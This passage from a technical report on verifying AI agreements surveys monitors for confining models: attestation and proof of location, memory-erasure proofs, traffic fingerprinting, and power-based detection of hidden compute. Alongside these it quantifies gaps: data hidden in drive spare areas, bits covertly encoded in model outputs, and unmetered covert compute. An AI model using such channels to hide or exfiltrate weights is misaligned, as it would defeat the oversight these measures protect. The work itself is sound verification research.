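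The parts list would correctly show a genuine 960 GB drive even if the operator hid data in the drive's spare area, which the server cannot access directly. To hide data there, the operator would probably have to alter the drive's firmware. A firmware hash could reveal this, but only if an unaltered part of the drive computes it. Old data can also remain in the spare area without tampering, because a drive writes the new version of a file to different cells and may erase the old ones much later. Overwriting all 960 GB that the server can access therefore does not guarantee that the drive holds no old data.

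### Inspection, sampling and seals

X-rays can show an extra chip beneath a larger one, inside a connector or between the layers of a circuit board. The inspector compares the image with an X-ray of a unit known to be clean. The image does not show what a flash chip stores or which program a controller runs, and an ordinary inspection machine cannot resolve the transistors in a modern chip.

| Check | Interposer on the memory bus | Copy in a drive's spare area |
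|---|---|---|
| Signed parts list | Has no entry for it | Lists the drive, which is genuine |
| SPDM and firmware hashes | Get no answer from the board | May reveal altered firmware |
| Opening the case | Can reveal the board | Reveals nothing |
| X-ray | Can reveal the board | May reveal extra chips, but no data |
| Seal on the case | Reveals that someone opened it after sealing | Does not help if the operator uses only software |

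Inspecting every server is expensive, so a verifier may choose some at random. Suppose there are N servers, of which the operator has altered m. The verifier inspects k of them, and an inspection finds an alteration with probability q. The chance of finding at least one altered server is approximately

1 − (1 − qk/N)ᵐ.

The results for 100 inspections among 1,000 servers are:

| Altered servers | Inspection never misses (q = 1) | Inspection misses half (q = 0.5) |
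|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Ruiloba Portilla describes proposals to track random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody can assemble large numbers of them into undeclared clusters. Sampling is good at finding widespread violations like these, but it is much less useful against theft of a model, because one altered server can be enough to steal it.

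q matters as much as the number of inspections, and testing is a much better way to determine it than relying on a manufacturer's estimate. The verifier can run the test by hiding altered machines among normal ones and counting how many the inspectors find.

An inspection covers only one moment, but a tamper-evident enclosure can reveal whether anyone has opened the machine between visits. A simple enclosure has a seal with a random pattern that is hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it at the next visit. A more elaborate enclosure has sensors or a fine wire mesh in its walls, and if opened, it records the event or erases the machine's keys. Cameras can also watch the room, but Ruiloba Portilla warns that they must be tamper-evident themselves and that a sophisticated attack could still get around them.

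Sealed servers are inconvenient to run. If 5% of 10,000 servers need a repair each year, technicians have to open 500 of them, or about ten a week. Each time, an inspector has to watch the repair and apply a new seal, or the verifier has to trust the technician.

### Evidence that a machine is in a guarded building

According to MITRE, technical attestation cannot provide evidence of physical security. After the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks, several projects tried to add that evidence by having someone vouch for the machine's location or owner.

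Google publishes the firmware it uses for confidential virtual machines, and anyone with a suitable processor can run it at home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that the resulting TDX attestation report looks just like one from a Google data center. When that post appeared, Google provided no signature tying such a report to its buildings.

#### A signature from the machine's owner

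The simplest remedy is for the owner to sign a list of its machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's version as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in this statement with the one in the attestation evidence. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so a company can cancel the statement by resetting the machine before selling it.

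*TEE Anchor* applies the same idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and lets any organization act as the signer. In its tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The check also limits the damage from a stolen attestation key. An attacker who extracts a key from a server in a garage can forge reports, but the reports can still be traced to that server's identifier, which is not on the list.

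The owner's signature is evidence of who owns the machine, but it is evidence that the machine is in a guarded building only if the owner keeps it there.

#### Data Center Execution Assurance

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the protocol in *Proof of Cloud*, also checks the software beneath the confidential virtual machine. For a customer who rents a whole physical server, it works as follows:

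1. The cloud company signs a certificate for the physical TPM in each server it guards.
2. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. It records the results in the physical TPM's registers.
3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers contain the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
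4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
5. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the TDX report and a signed report from the virtual TPM. It checks the signatures, the nonce, the key's hash and the measurements that the two reports have in common.

The protocol is meant to stop an operator from running the virtual machine in a garage while forwarding the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Both servers may have the same measurements, but the company's certificate identifies the one whose TPM replied, and a reply signed with a different key fails the check against the hash in the TDX report. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* adds that a time limit on replies can reveal a long relay.

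The prototype runs on Intel machines in Google's cloud. The protocol does not yet work on AMD processors because AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers for recording software loaded after launch. Customers who rent only a virtual machine get a weaker guarantee because the cloud company controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates.

#### Witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a database of machines checked by its members, who include companies that use TEEs. People visit a machine to confirm which provider controls it, and the alliance records its chip identifier. *TEE Anchor* reports that new entries need a majority vote. In December 2025, zkVerify (2025) described a session in which participants sent random challenges and checked TDX reports live, and said "a sixth machine" would follow in the coming weeks. At that rate, the method could cover a few important machines but not a data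 center. The alliance also plans a version with DCEA's TPM check and one with continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared.

Witnesses make the verifier less dependent on the cloud company's signature, but once the witnesses leave, the company's guards again decide who can touch the machine.

### When the cloud company is the suspect

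DCEA assumes that the cloud company does not tamper with its own servers. *Proof of Cloud* defends this assumption by arguing that the company would lose more in reputation and future revenue from an attack than it could gain. Flashbots says the aim is to make trust in cloud companies explicit, with a named company that others can hold accountable, rather than to remove that trust.

Proof of location helps when the operator under suspicion is the cloud company's customer. Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent runs beyond the developer's reach. Without evidence of location, the server could be in the developer's office with an interposer attached. If Google vouches that the server is in its data center, the developer would have to get past Google's guards or find an accomplice inside to attach one.

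Proof of location helps very little when the cloud company hosts its own models or acts for a government that is party to a treaty. The company could fit an interposer to a server in its own laboratory and sign a certificate for that server, which would then pass all the verifier's checks. The company's reputation is also a weaker safeguard if its government orders the violation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that a government can compel a cloud company to cooperate without its customers ever finding out.

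A correct endorsement can go out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a dishonest data center operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine would keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A shorter expiry date helps only if someone checks that the machine is still there before renewing the endorsement.

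If the cloud company is the suspect, somebody else has to sign. An inspectorate could use *TEE Anchor*'s method: inspect a server, seal it, sign its chip identifier, and revoke the signature if the seal breaks. But *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers have no physical access to the endorsed machines, and the cloud company would have it every day. The inspectorate would therefore have to rely on seals and cameras instead of guards. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a similar arrangement for machines outside the cloud, with a certifying authority, tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) also proposes certification with intrusion detection and cites Apple as an example. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Apple's system does not let third parties verify it independently, so it is not a complete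 model for an inspectorate.

Proof of location also does not limit the number of instances, since two clones in the same guarded building would both pass. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a public register of the virtual TPMs' signing keys, which a verifier could check for duplicates. This could reveal a clone that reused the original's key, but a clone with a new key would look like any other machine in the building.

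## Proving that memory has been erased

A parts list or an X-ray can show that a machine contains a drive, but not what the drive stores. To rule out a hidden copy, a verifier can have the machine overwrite its memory and prove that it did so. The verifier chooses enough random data to fill the memory, has the machine store it, and then asks for it back. Because the memory has a fixed size, a machine that returns all the data had no room for anything else.

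Researchers call this a proof of secure erasure. It doesn't use a signing key or a trusted processor, so extracting every key from the machine gives an operator no advantage. But the verifier needs to know how much memory the machine has and which machine is responding.

### Sending random data and reading it back

Perito and Tsudik introduced the method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They wanted to clear malware from small devices such as wireless sensors before installing new software. For a device with n bits of memory, the protocol works as follows:

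1. The verifier sends n random bits, and the device writes them over its whole memory.
2. The device reads all n bits and sends them back.
3. The verifier compares them with the originals. If they match, it sends the new software.
4. The device confirms that the software has arrived, if necessary with a checksum.

The steps must not overlap. Otherwise the device could return the first bits early and reuse their space for the last ones.

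Suppose the device keeps y bits of old data, which leaves n − y bits for the random data. Those n − y bits can take 2ⁿ⁻ʸ values, but there are 2ⁿ possible random strings. The device can therefore return the right string in at most one case out of 2ʸ, however it compresses the data. Keeping even a 32-byte key, which is 256 bits, limits the chance of success to at most 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker cannot alter the hardware, that a small read-only program does the writing and sending, and that the device communicates only with the verifier. They remark that such software checks are impossible in general if the attacker can modify the hardware. For example, an operator could add a memory chip that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier therefore still needs an inspection to establish which chips are there, even though it doesn't have to trust what the operator's chips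 report.

Sending the full contents of memory in both directions is slow on a small device, so the device can instead return a short keyed hash of the data. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) that the key is the last bits the verifier sends, so the device cannot start computing the hash until all the data has arrived. The guarantee then depends on the hash function, and Gil-Pons and colleagues note that the security proof is only informal.

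### Generating the data from a short seed

The verifier can also avoid sending the data by sending a short seed from which the device computes it. The difficulty is that a device that can compute the data may not need to store it. Suppose the device fills its memory with a chain of hashes, called labels:

L₁ = H(seed), L₂ = H(L₁), L₃ = H(L₂), and so on.

A cheating device could free 90% of its memory by storing only every tenth label and recomputing any other with at most nine hashes.

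Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010) proposed a remedy in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*. They designed hash functions with a short description that nobody can compute without a large amount of space, as the published version, *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (2011), puts it. The device arranges its labels in a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, and computes the label of each node v from the labels of the nodes with arrows into it:

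L(v) = H(v ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_d)).

The security proof models this computation as a pebble game. A pebble on a node means that the device has that node's label in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node only when all the nodes with arrows into it have one, and may remove pebbles to use them elsewhere. The number of pebbles needed to reach the end corresponds to the memory needed for the computation. One or two pebbles are enough for a chain, but on a suitable graph with many cross-connections, a player with too few pebbles cannot finish or has to repeat a lot of work.

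The computation this protocol requires grows with the square of the memory size, so a million times as much memory takes a trillion times as much computation. Gil-Pons and colleagues report that a later protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias is much faster on large memories, but its proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

### Helpers elsewhere

All these protocols fail if the device can get help from another device. An infected sensor could forward the random data to a nearby laptop, keep its own memory unchanged, and pass on the laptop's answers. Perito and Tsudik exclude this by requiring radio silence, which a verifier can try to enforce by jamming other devices. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that an attacker can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands.

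Trujillo-Rasua proposes measuring how long each answer takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if an answer arrives after time t, its sender was at most ct/2 away from the verifier, where c is the speed of light. He proves that no protocol works if the helper can be right next to the verifier, but a secure protocol exists if the helper has to stay beyond some minimum distance, however small.

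*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) works out how likely a cheating device is to pass such a test. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for one randomly chosen block, which the device must look up and return within a time limit. The verifier repeats this for r rounds and accepts the proof only if every answer is correct and on time.

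In their model, the distant helper has unlimited memory and computing power and can send the device anything it likes between rounds. It is too far away only to answer during a round. The device therefore needs to have almost every block in its memory at the start of each round. If it has room for only M of the m blocks, its chance of passing all r rounds is approximately at most (M/m)ʳ. In their example, a device with 100 KB of memory tries to hide 6 KB of malware. It can store 94% of the blocks, so 112 rounds reduce its chance of success to

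0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.001.

This figure assumes that the device never guesses. The proven bound for an unrestricted attacker is somewhat weaker.

If the device generates its data from a seed, the time limit must also be too short for it to recompute a missing label. Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph for this purpose. If the verifier may ask for any of m labels and the device has stored only s, at least m − s of the possible questions require a chain of at least γ hashes. Each hash depends on the one before, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain. The test is secure if the device cannot compute a chain of γ hashes within the time limit.

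The device can also compute this graph almost entirely in the space that the final labels will occupy. This matters because it cannot erase the working space it still needs. The researchers' prototype program took up 3.4 KB. (They also distinguish their protocols from data-destruction tools, which are meant to defeat a forensic laboratory that examines the memory afterwards.)

### Measurements on small devices

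Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers from Texas Instruments, with a laptop one metre away as the verifier. The table gives the total time for six of the protocols, with the fastest hash function for each device. The seventh, Karame and Li's variant of Perito and Tsudik's protocol, took almost exactly as long as the original.

| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Resists a distant helper | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
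|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All | No | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | All | No | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

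No protocol was best on all three devices. The CC2652 computes hashes quickly but had a slow Bluetooth connection, so sending all the data took longer than generating it on the device. The other two had less communication overhead and slower processors, which favoured sending the data. The protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues did well because the memories were so small, although its computation grows quadratically with memory size. Depending on the hash function, filling 8 KB with the full graph on the CC2652 took between 2.1 and 60.0 seconds.

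The 90% figure comes from running 71 timed rounds and accepting a 0.1% chance of missing a cheating device. To reach 99%, the verifier would need hundreds of rounds.

These experiments measured speed and did not test a complete wipe. The program overwrote a fixed 2 KB array on the F5529, which has 138 KB of memory. One of the hash functions, BLAKE3, took up more than 20 KB by itself, and the device cannot erase a program while running it.

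### Wiping an AI server

Amodo Design has adapted the graph method to AI servers, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The engineers tested it on NVIDIA H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD EPYC processor. They then scaled the results to a compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, one of the units that make up a rack. The procedure is:

1. The operator starts the machine with a minimal operating system that contains only what the wipe needs.
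2. The verifier sends a seed. The machine computes labels from it and fills the main memory, the GPU memory and the disks.
3. The verifier asks for labels at random locations, sets a time limit for each answer, and compares the answers with labels it has computed itself.
4. The operator reinstalls the normal software.

All the memory has to be full at the same moment. If the verifier tested one disk after another, the operator could move the hidden data to a disk that was not being tested. The operator could also move data between trays, so the verifier would have to wipe every connected machine in the cluster at the same time.

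The engineers assumed a time limit of 1 millisecond. The processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second on short inputs, so within the limit a cheating machine could manage

40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

In the chosen graph, recomputing a missing label takes at least 2¹⁶ (65,536) hash computations. The GPU and the main processor use different hash functions so that neither can quickly recompute the other's labels.

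Most of the computation goes into intermediate labels that the machine later overwrites. To fill 130 GiB with 32-byte labels, the machine needs about 4.4 billion of them, but a single graph of that size takes 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 61 hours. The engineers therefore divided the memory into chunks of at least 65,536 labels, each with its own graph. The work per label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. Reducing the graph from about 2³² labels to 2¹⁶ cuts this work to about

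(16/32)² = 1/4.

The chunks can also run in parallel on 32 processor threads. With these changes, samdorey estimates that a GB200 tray without its disks would take 43 minutes.

With disks, the estimate rises to more than 24 hours for 15 TB of storage, because writing is the bottleneck. The engineers' 1 TB drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB per second. Filling it took about 1 hour and 35 minutes. Writing to several drives in parallel might help, but the engineers have not yet tested this. Sending the data from outside would not remove the bottleneck. The 500 TB needed for a whole rack would take two to three hours to arrive at 400 gigabits per second, and the machines would still have to write it to their disks.

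The minimal operating system and its drivers have to stay in memory during the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with 2 GB of memory, the engineers wiped more than 1,900 MB and an attached drive. For a large server, they expect to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, but they still have to reduce the space the GPU drivers occupy. They have not worked out how to wipe the memory of network switches.

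The time limit also needs more work. The engineers consider 1 millisecond a safe overestimate of the delay on a fast data-center network, where reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and a switch adds microseconds. But in 1 millisecond, a signal can travel through about 100 km of optical fibre and back, so another server in the same building could easily supply the missing labels. The margin against recomputation is also small, since a chip that computed these hashes 1.6 times as fast would reach 65,536 within the limit. A verifier who suspects a government or a chip company would want a much shorter limit, a larger graph or both.

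The timings are early results. Samdorey had to correct the original timings because they did not account for part of the security requirement, and the GB200 figures are extrapolations.

### Testing a GPU that is still in use

A full wipe stops the machine's normal work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that reserves part of a GPU's memory for random data and checks at unpredictable times that the data is still there. In the main test, the random data took up 60 GB of an H100's memory. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU must compute a hash that reads the data in an unpredictable order. This takes longer if the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory, because the GPU then has to fetch it over a slower connection.

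The difference was more than 350 milliseconds, enough to separate the two cases easily. The researchers also ran the test alongside language models of different sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed so much GPU memory that part of the random data spilled into main memory, which they could detect from the delay. The test barely slowed the language models or increased power use, but it permanently occupied 60 GB of memory.

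Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as statistical indications, not cryptographic proof. They did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Their method identifies a type of GPU by its rounding errors, but it cannot identify an individual chip. A second H100 could therefore hold the random data and respond in place of the first. The researchers accept this possibility in their threat model, but a verifier looking for hidden copies could not do so without also testing the second GPU.

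Even when the random data stays in place, the operator can use the rest of the memory. On an H100, which usually has 80 GB, that leaves about 20 GB, which is too little for a 140 GB model but more than enough for a conversation log. The test is therefore most useful between full wipes, to detect large models on GPUs that are supposed to be idle.

### Hidden weights and hidden transcripts

In a spot check, the chance of finding hidden data depends on how much memory it takes up. If the operator withholds a fraction f of the memory and the verifier tests k random blocks, the chance that at least one test hits a missing block is

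1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 1% and k = 500, this is about 99%. The table applies the formula to a server with eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB of GPU memory). It assumes 32-byte blocks and a machine that can neither recompute a missing block nor fetch it in time.

| Hidden data | Fraction of memory | Found with 500 tests | Found with 10,000 tests | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights (140 GB) | 22% | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | 19 |
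| 1% of the memory (6.4 GB) | 1% | 99% | Almost certainly | 459 |
| Transcript of 100,000 tokens (213 kB) | 0.000033% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 13.8 million |
| Cryptographic key (32 bytes) | 0.000000005% | 0.0000025% | 0.00005% | 92 billion |

At 1 millisecond per test, a verifier could find the model in a fraction of a second, but would need almost four hours for a 99% chance of finding the transcript and nearly three years for the same chance of finding the key.

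Reading back the whole memory, as in Perito and Tsudik's protocol, removes the element of chance. It is also surprisingly fast, since at 400 gigabits per second, 640 GB takes

640 × 8 / 400 = 12.8 seconds.

But those 12.8 seconds give a machine that generated its data from a seed enough time to recompute a small missing part. The transcript would fit in one of Amodo's chunks, which can be as small as 2 MiB. By the figures above, the machine could rebuild such a chunk with roughly 34 million hashes, in about a second on one processor thread, using the space of chunks it had already returned. For a full readback, the verifier should therefore send random data instead of a seed.

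The verifier also has to disconnect the machine from everything else during the readback, because a helper could supply 213 kB in a couple of milliseconds over an ordinary network. Setting a separate time limit for each 32-byte block would be impractical, because testing all 20 billion blocks at 1 millisecond each would take more than seven months. But if the machine is disconnected and its data came from the verifier, a full readback can detect even 32 missing bytes, the size of a key.

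It still cannot detect anything in the memory that the wipe leaves out. If the wipe leaves out 1 GiB per tray, each tray has room for up to 5,000 transcripts of this length. A 140 GB model would not fit in that space, but an operator could split it across about 130 trays if the operating system and drivers needed none of the space. A large cluster can have that many trays, so a verifier searching for weights should add up the unwiped memory across the whole cluster.

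An operator can also copy the data to an undeclared device before the test and then honestly wipe the declared machines. This doesn't matter when the aim is to remove malware, because the tested device is clean either way. But under an agreement to confine a model, the copy is itself the violation. Sending 140 GB of weights over a gigabit connection takes almost 19 minutes and is much more likely to stand out in network records than sending a transcript. An erasure test can therefore rule out hidden weights far more readily than a hidden transcript, and only on the devices that the verifier tests.

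## Copies outside the inspected machines

Testing a machine can't reveal a copy stored elsewhere, because reading ordinary data leaves the original unchanged. Suppose a machine holds data x and answers a challenge c with A(x, c). If the operator has already copied x to a memory card, the machine still holds x and gives the same answer. So the answer, whether it is an attestation report, a counter value or a proof of erasure, can't show whether the card exists.

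A trusted log of every read could contain that information. The verifier would then be relying on a record of past events, and would need to know that the operator could not read the data without adding to the log.

### Certified deletion of quantum data

Unlike ordinary data, data encoded in quantum particles can be destroyed by reading them. Broadbent and Islam (2020) used this property in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* to let the recipient of an encrypted message prove that they have deleted it.

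A photon can carry a bit in its polarization, either upright (horizontal for 0, vertical for 1) or diagonally (leaning left or right). A measurement of the matching kind gives the bit. A measurement of the other kind gives a random result and destroys the bit. Nobody can make an exact copy of a photon in an unknown state, so a recipient can't copy it first and try both. In outline, the scheme works as follows:

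1. The sender encodes random bits in many photons, some upright and some diagonal, and keeps the pattern secret. She uses the upright bits to encrypt the message.
2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and returns the results. This destroys the upright bits.
3. The sender compares the results with the diagonal bits she encoded. If they match, the recipient can no longer read the message, even if the secret pattern leaks later.

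A recipient who had secretly measured every photon upright would have to guess the diagonal results. With 100 diagonal photons, the chance of guessing every result correctly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The proof of deletion works only if the recipient has not yet had the key. Someone with the key can measure each photon in the right way, read the message, and still return the correct diagonal results. A GPU needs both a model's weights and the text it processes as ordinary bits. Once the operator's machines have been able to read either, the operator may have an ordinary copy, and deleting the quantum version does not prove that this copy is gone. The scheme could at most protect an unopened backup, and it would need more than a trillion photons for 140 GB of weights.

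### Watching from a known start

For ordinary data, the verifier has to start from a moment when the data exist only inside a known space, and then check everything that leaves. Such a starting point exists for a new model if the verifier wipes the machines and installs the monitoring before training begins, and for an agent's private key if the agent generates it in protected memory. There is none for a model that the operator has already used elsewhere for months, or for one with public weights.

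Monitoring also has to be continuous, because three copies of the 140 GB model could leave over a gigabit connection in one unmonitored hour. A copy could also leave on a memory card weighing less than a gram.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes physical security a precondition. Guards or cameras would watch who enters the data center and which devices they touch, and sensors would listen for suspicious radio and sound signals. The rest of the design deals with the network.

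### Fingerprints of all traffic

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Recording everything would give the verifier the operator's secrets, so the taps in this design send the verifier only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which has the same lead author, gives the most detailed version. It builds on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" of a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. The combined procedure is:

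1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway. The gateway replaces the parts of each packet that a sender could choose freely, such as connection numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. This removes places where someone could hide a message.
2. A processor trusted by the verifier hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the hashes out. The operator receives the same light signal through an optical splitter and can check that it contains only correct hashes.
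3. The operator stores the traffic. The hashes prevent the operator from substituting different traffic later.
4. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator then feeds the matching traffic into a sealed cluster inside the data center.
5. The sealed cluster checks the hashes, runs the declared work again and compares the results with the recorded traffic. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply part of this cluster, and it releases a verdict only if all the parts agree.

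The replacement values in step 1 must be random, and neither side must be able to choose them alone. So one side commits to a number a and the other to a number b before either reveals its number, and the gateway uses a ⊕ b. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

With this arrangement, the two governments have to inspect only passive parts, such as fused glass fibres, and do not need a chip that both trust. Cankaya considers such a chip unrealistic, and points out that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

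In step 5, an honest operator's output may differ slightly from the rerun because of the rounding problem described earlier. Cankaya proposes that the operator record what determines the order of the additions, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. He has reproduced the rounding of a small language model in software this way, but the program is not yet optimized for speed.

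Nobody has yet built the complete system. The simulation in the Oxford fingerprinting paper handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have run a similar packet-cleaning device at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. It is harder to show that data can leave only through the gateway.

### How long a copy takes to leave

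Cankaya argues that limiting hidden signals sent by radio, sound or power line to less than kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. Whether that limit is enough depends on what the operator wants to copy. The table compares a limit of one kilobit per second with two remaining channels through the gateway.

| Hidden channel | Key (32 bytes) | Transcript (213 kB) | Weights (140 GB) | Weights (1 TB) |
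|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked hardware failures, 1 kilobit per day | 6 hours | 4.7 years | 3 million years | 22 million years |
| Signals around the gateway, 1 kilobit per second | 0.3 seconds | 28 minutes | 35 years | 254 years |
| Choice of words in model outputs, 40 megabits per second | Microseconds | 0.04 seconds | 7.8 hours | 2.3 days |

The last rate is a worst case from the fingerprinting paper. If the check tolerates small rounding differences, about 0.1 bits per token can remain hidden in a model's answers. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

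200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

It assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that the operator controls every answer. Exact reruns would reduce the rate toward zero, so they matter more for protecting weights than any other improvement to the gateway.

Limiting outgoing data to one kilobit per second protects the weights well but a transcript poorly, and it does not protect a decryption key at all. An operator who already has the encrypted weights elsewhere may need only the key to steal the model. A verifier who wants to confine a model therefore has to keep encrypted copies inside the boundary too.

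The taps can even lead to more copies of transcripts. Users already have their part of the conversation, and the operator has to store all the traffic behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, or be able to reproduce it, for later checks. Anyone who has the weights and such a record can continue the conversation. The sealed cluster also needs the weights to rerun the model, which adds another copy to guard.

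Random checks of the records, like spot checks of memory, are much more likely to reveal large violations than small ones. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false. But if a single transcript went out in one of ten million records, the chance of finding it would be only 0.03%. The hashes are still useful later, because the verifier can go back to the relevant records if a copy turns up elsewhere.

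### Hidden computation in a power reading

A copy has to use chips when it runs, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes compute accounting. The operator declares all the work its AI chips have done, and the verifier checks that nothing is missing. Chips are easier to account for than data because stored data take up so little space.

A power meter outside the chips seems well suited to this, since every operation uses energy and the operator can't alter the reading with software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The total energy E is

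E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀,

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are their energy costs per operation, and E₀ is the energy used for everything else. The meter shows only E.

On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, a declared 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work at the highest cost could explain. If the declared work was cheaper, the difference could have paid for hidden operations, which can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds the equivalent of another 0.26 of its capacity. If the declared work takes up 42% of the capacity, the hidden work that the meter cannot exclude is

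0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

The unit is the number of operations the chip could do in the same time at full speed in the declared number format. The result can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is the worst case over all levels of declared work. Further knowledge or assumptions reduce it, and each row of the table includes those from the rows above.

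| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Rerunning the declared work shows its energy cost, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded the whole time | 0.059 |

A verifier could not get close to the 0.059 figure today, because no deployable method lets it observe the clock speed. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns the work. The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide up to 0.41 of the capacity in actual runs. They measured energy with the chip's own counter instead of an outside meter, and they tested only individual A100s. How to extend the calculation to a data center remains an open question.

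Even 0.059, which corresponds to about 18 trillion operations per second on an A100, is a lot for someone who wants to run one clone. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, two for each weight, so this is enough arithmetic for about 130 tokens per second. Memory limits would make a real clone slower, but one conversation needs far fewer than 130 tokens per second.

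### A current sensor that recognizes declared work

A sensor can also check what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which was inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and idling. The model raised an alarm when the current differed from the current during that work.

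The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though less than half an hour of that work was inference.

This is a promising result for detecting training on a known chip. But Kimpson used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights, and he measured the 99.9% on the data he had used during development. The operator in his tests did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on an honestly made reference recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted kind of work, the detector may raise constant false alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the recording is contaminated with training, the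 detector can miss hidden training, with no false alarms to reveal the problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and test the detector later with known examples of training.

The main limitation for detecting copies is that inference counted as permitted work. A second instance of the declared model also performs inference, so its current may look just like that of the first. The detector uses the pattern of the current, not its overall strength, so more of the same work may not stand out.

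Neither method can detect a stored copy, because the copy itself draws no power. An unplugged drive uses none, and a drive in a running server uses about the same amount whatever it contains. Power measurements therefore provide evidence about running instances (claim 3) but hardly any about stored copies (claim 4).

### The burden of proof

One copy found outside the boundary disproves claim 4, but no number of clean inspections proves it. Clean inspections can still make a copy less likely. Suppose the verifier initially thinks that there is a probability p that a copy left, and that the monitoring would have caught it with probability d. If there are no alarms, the probability becomes

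p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

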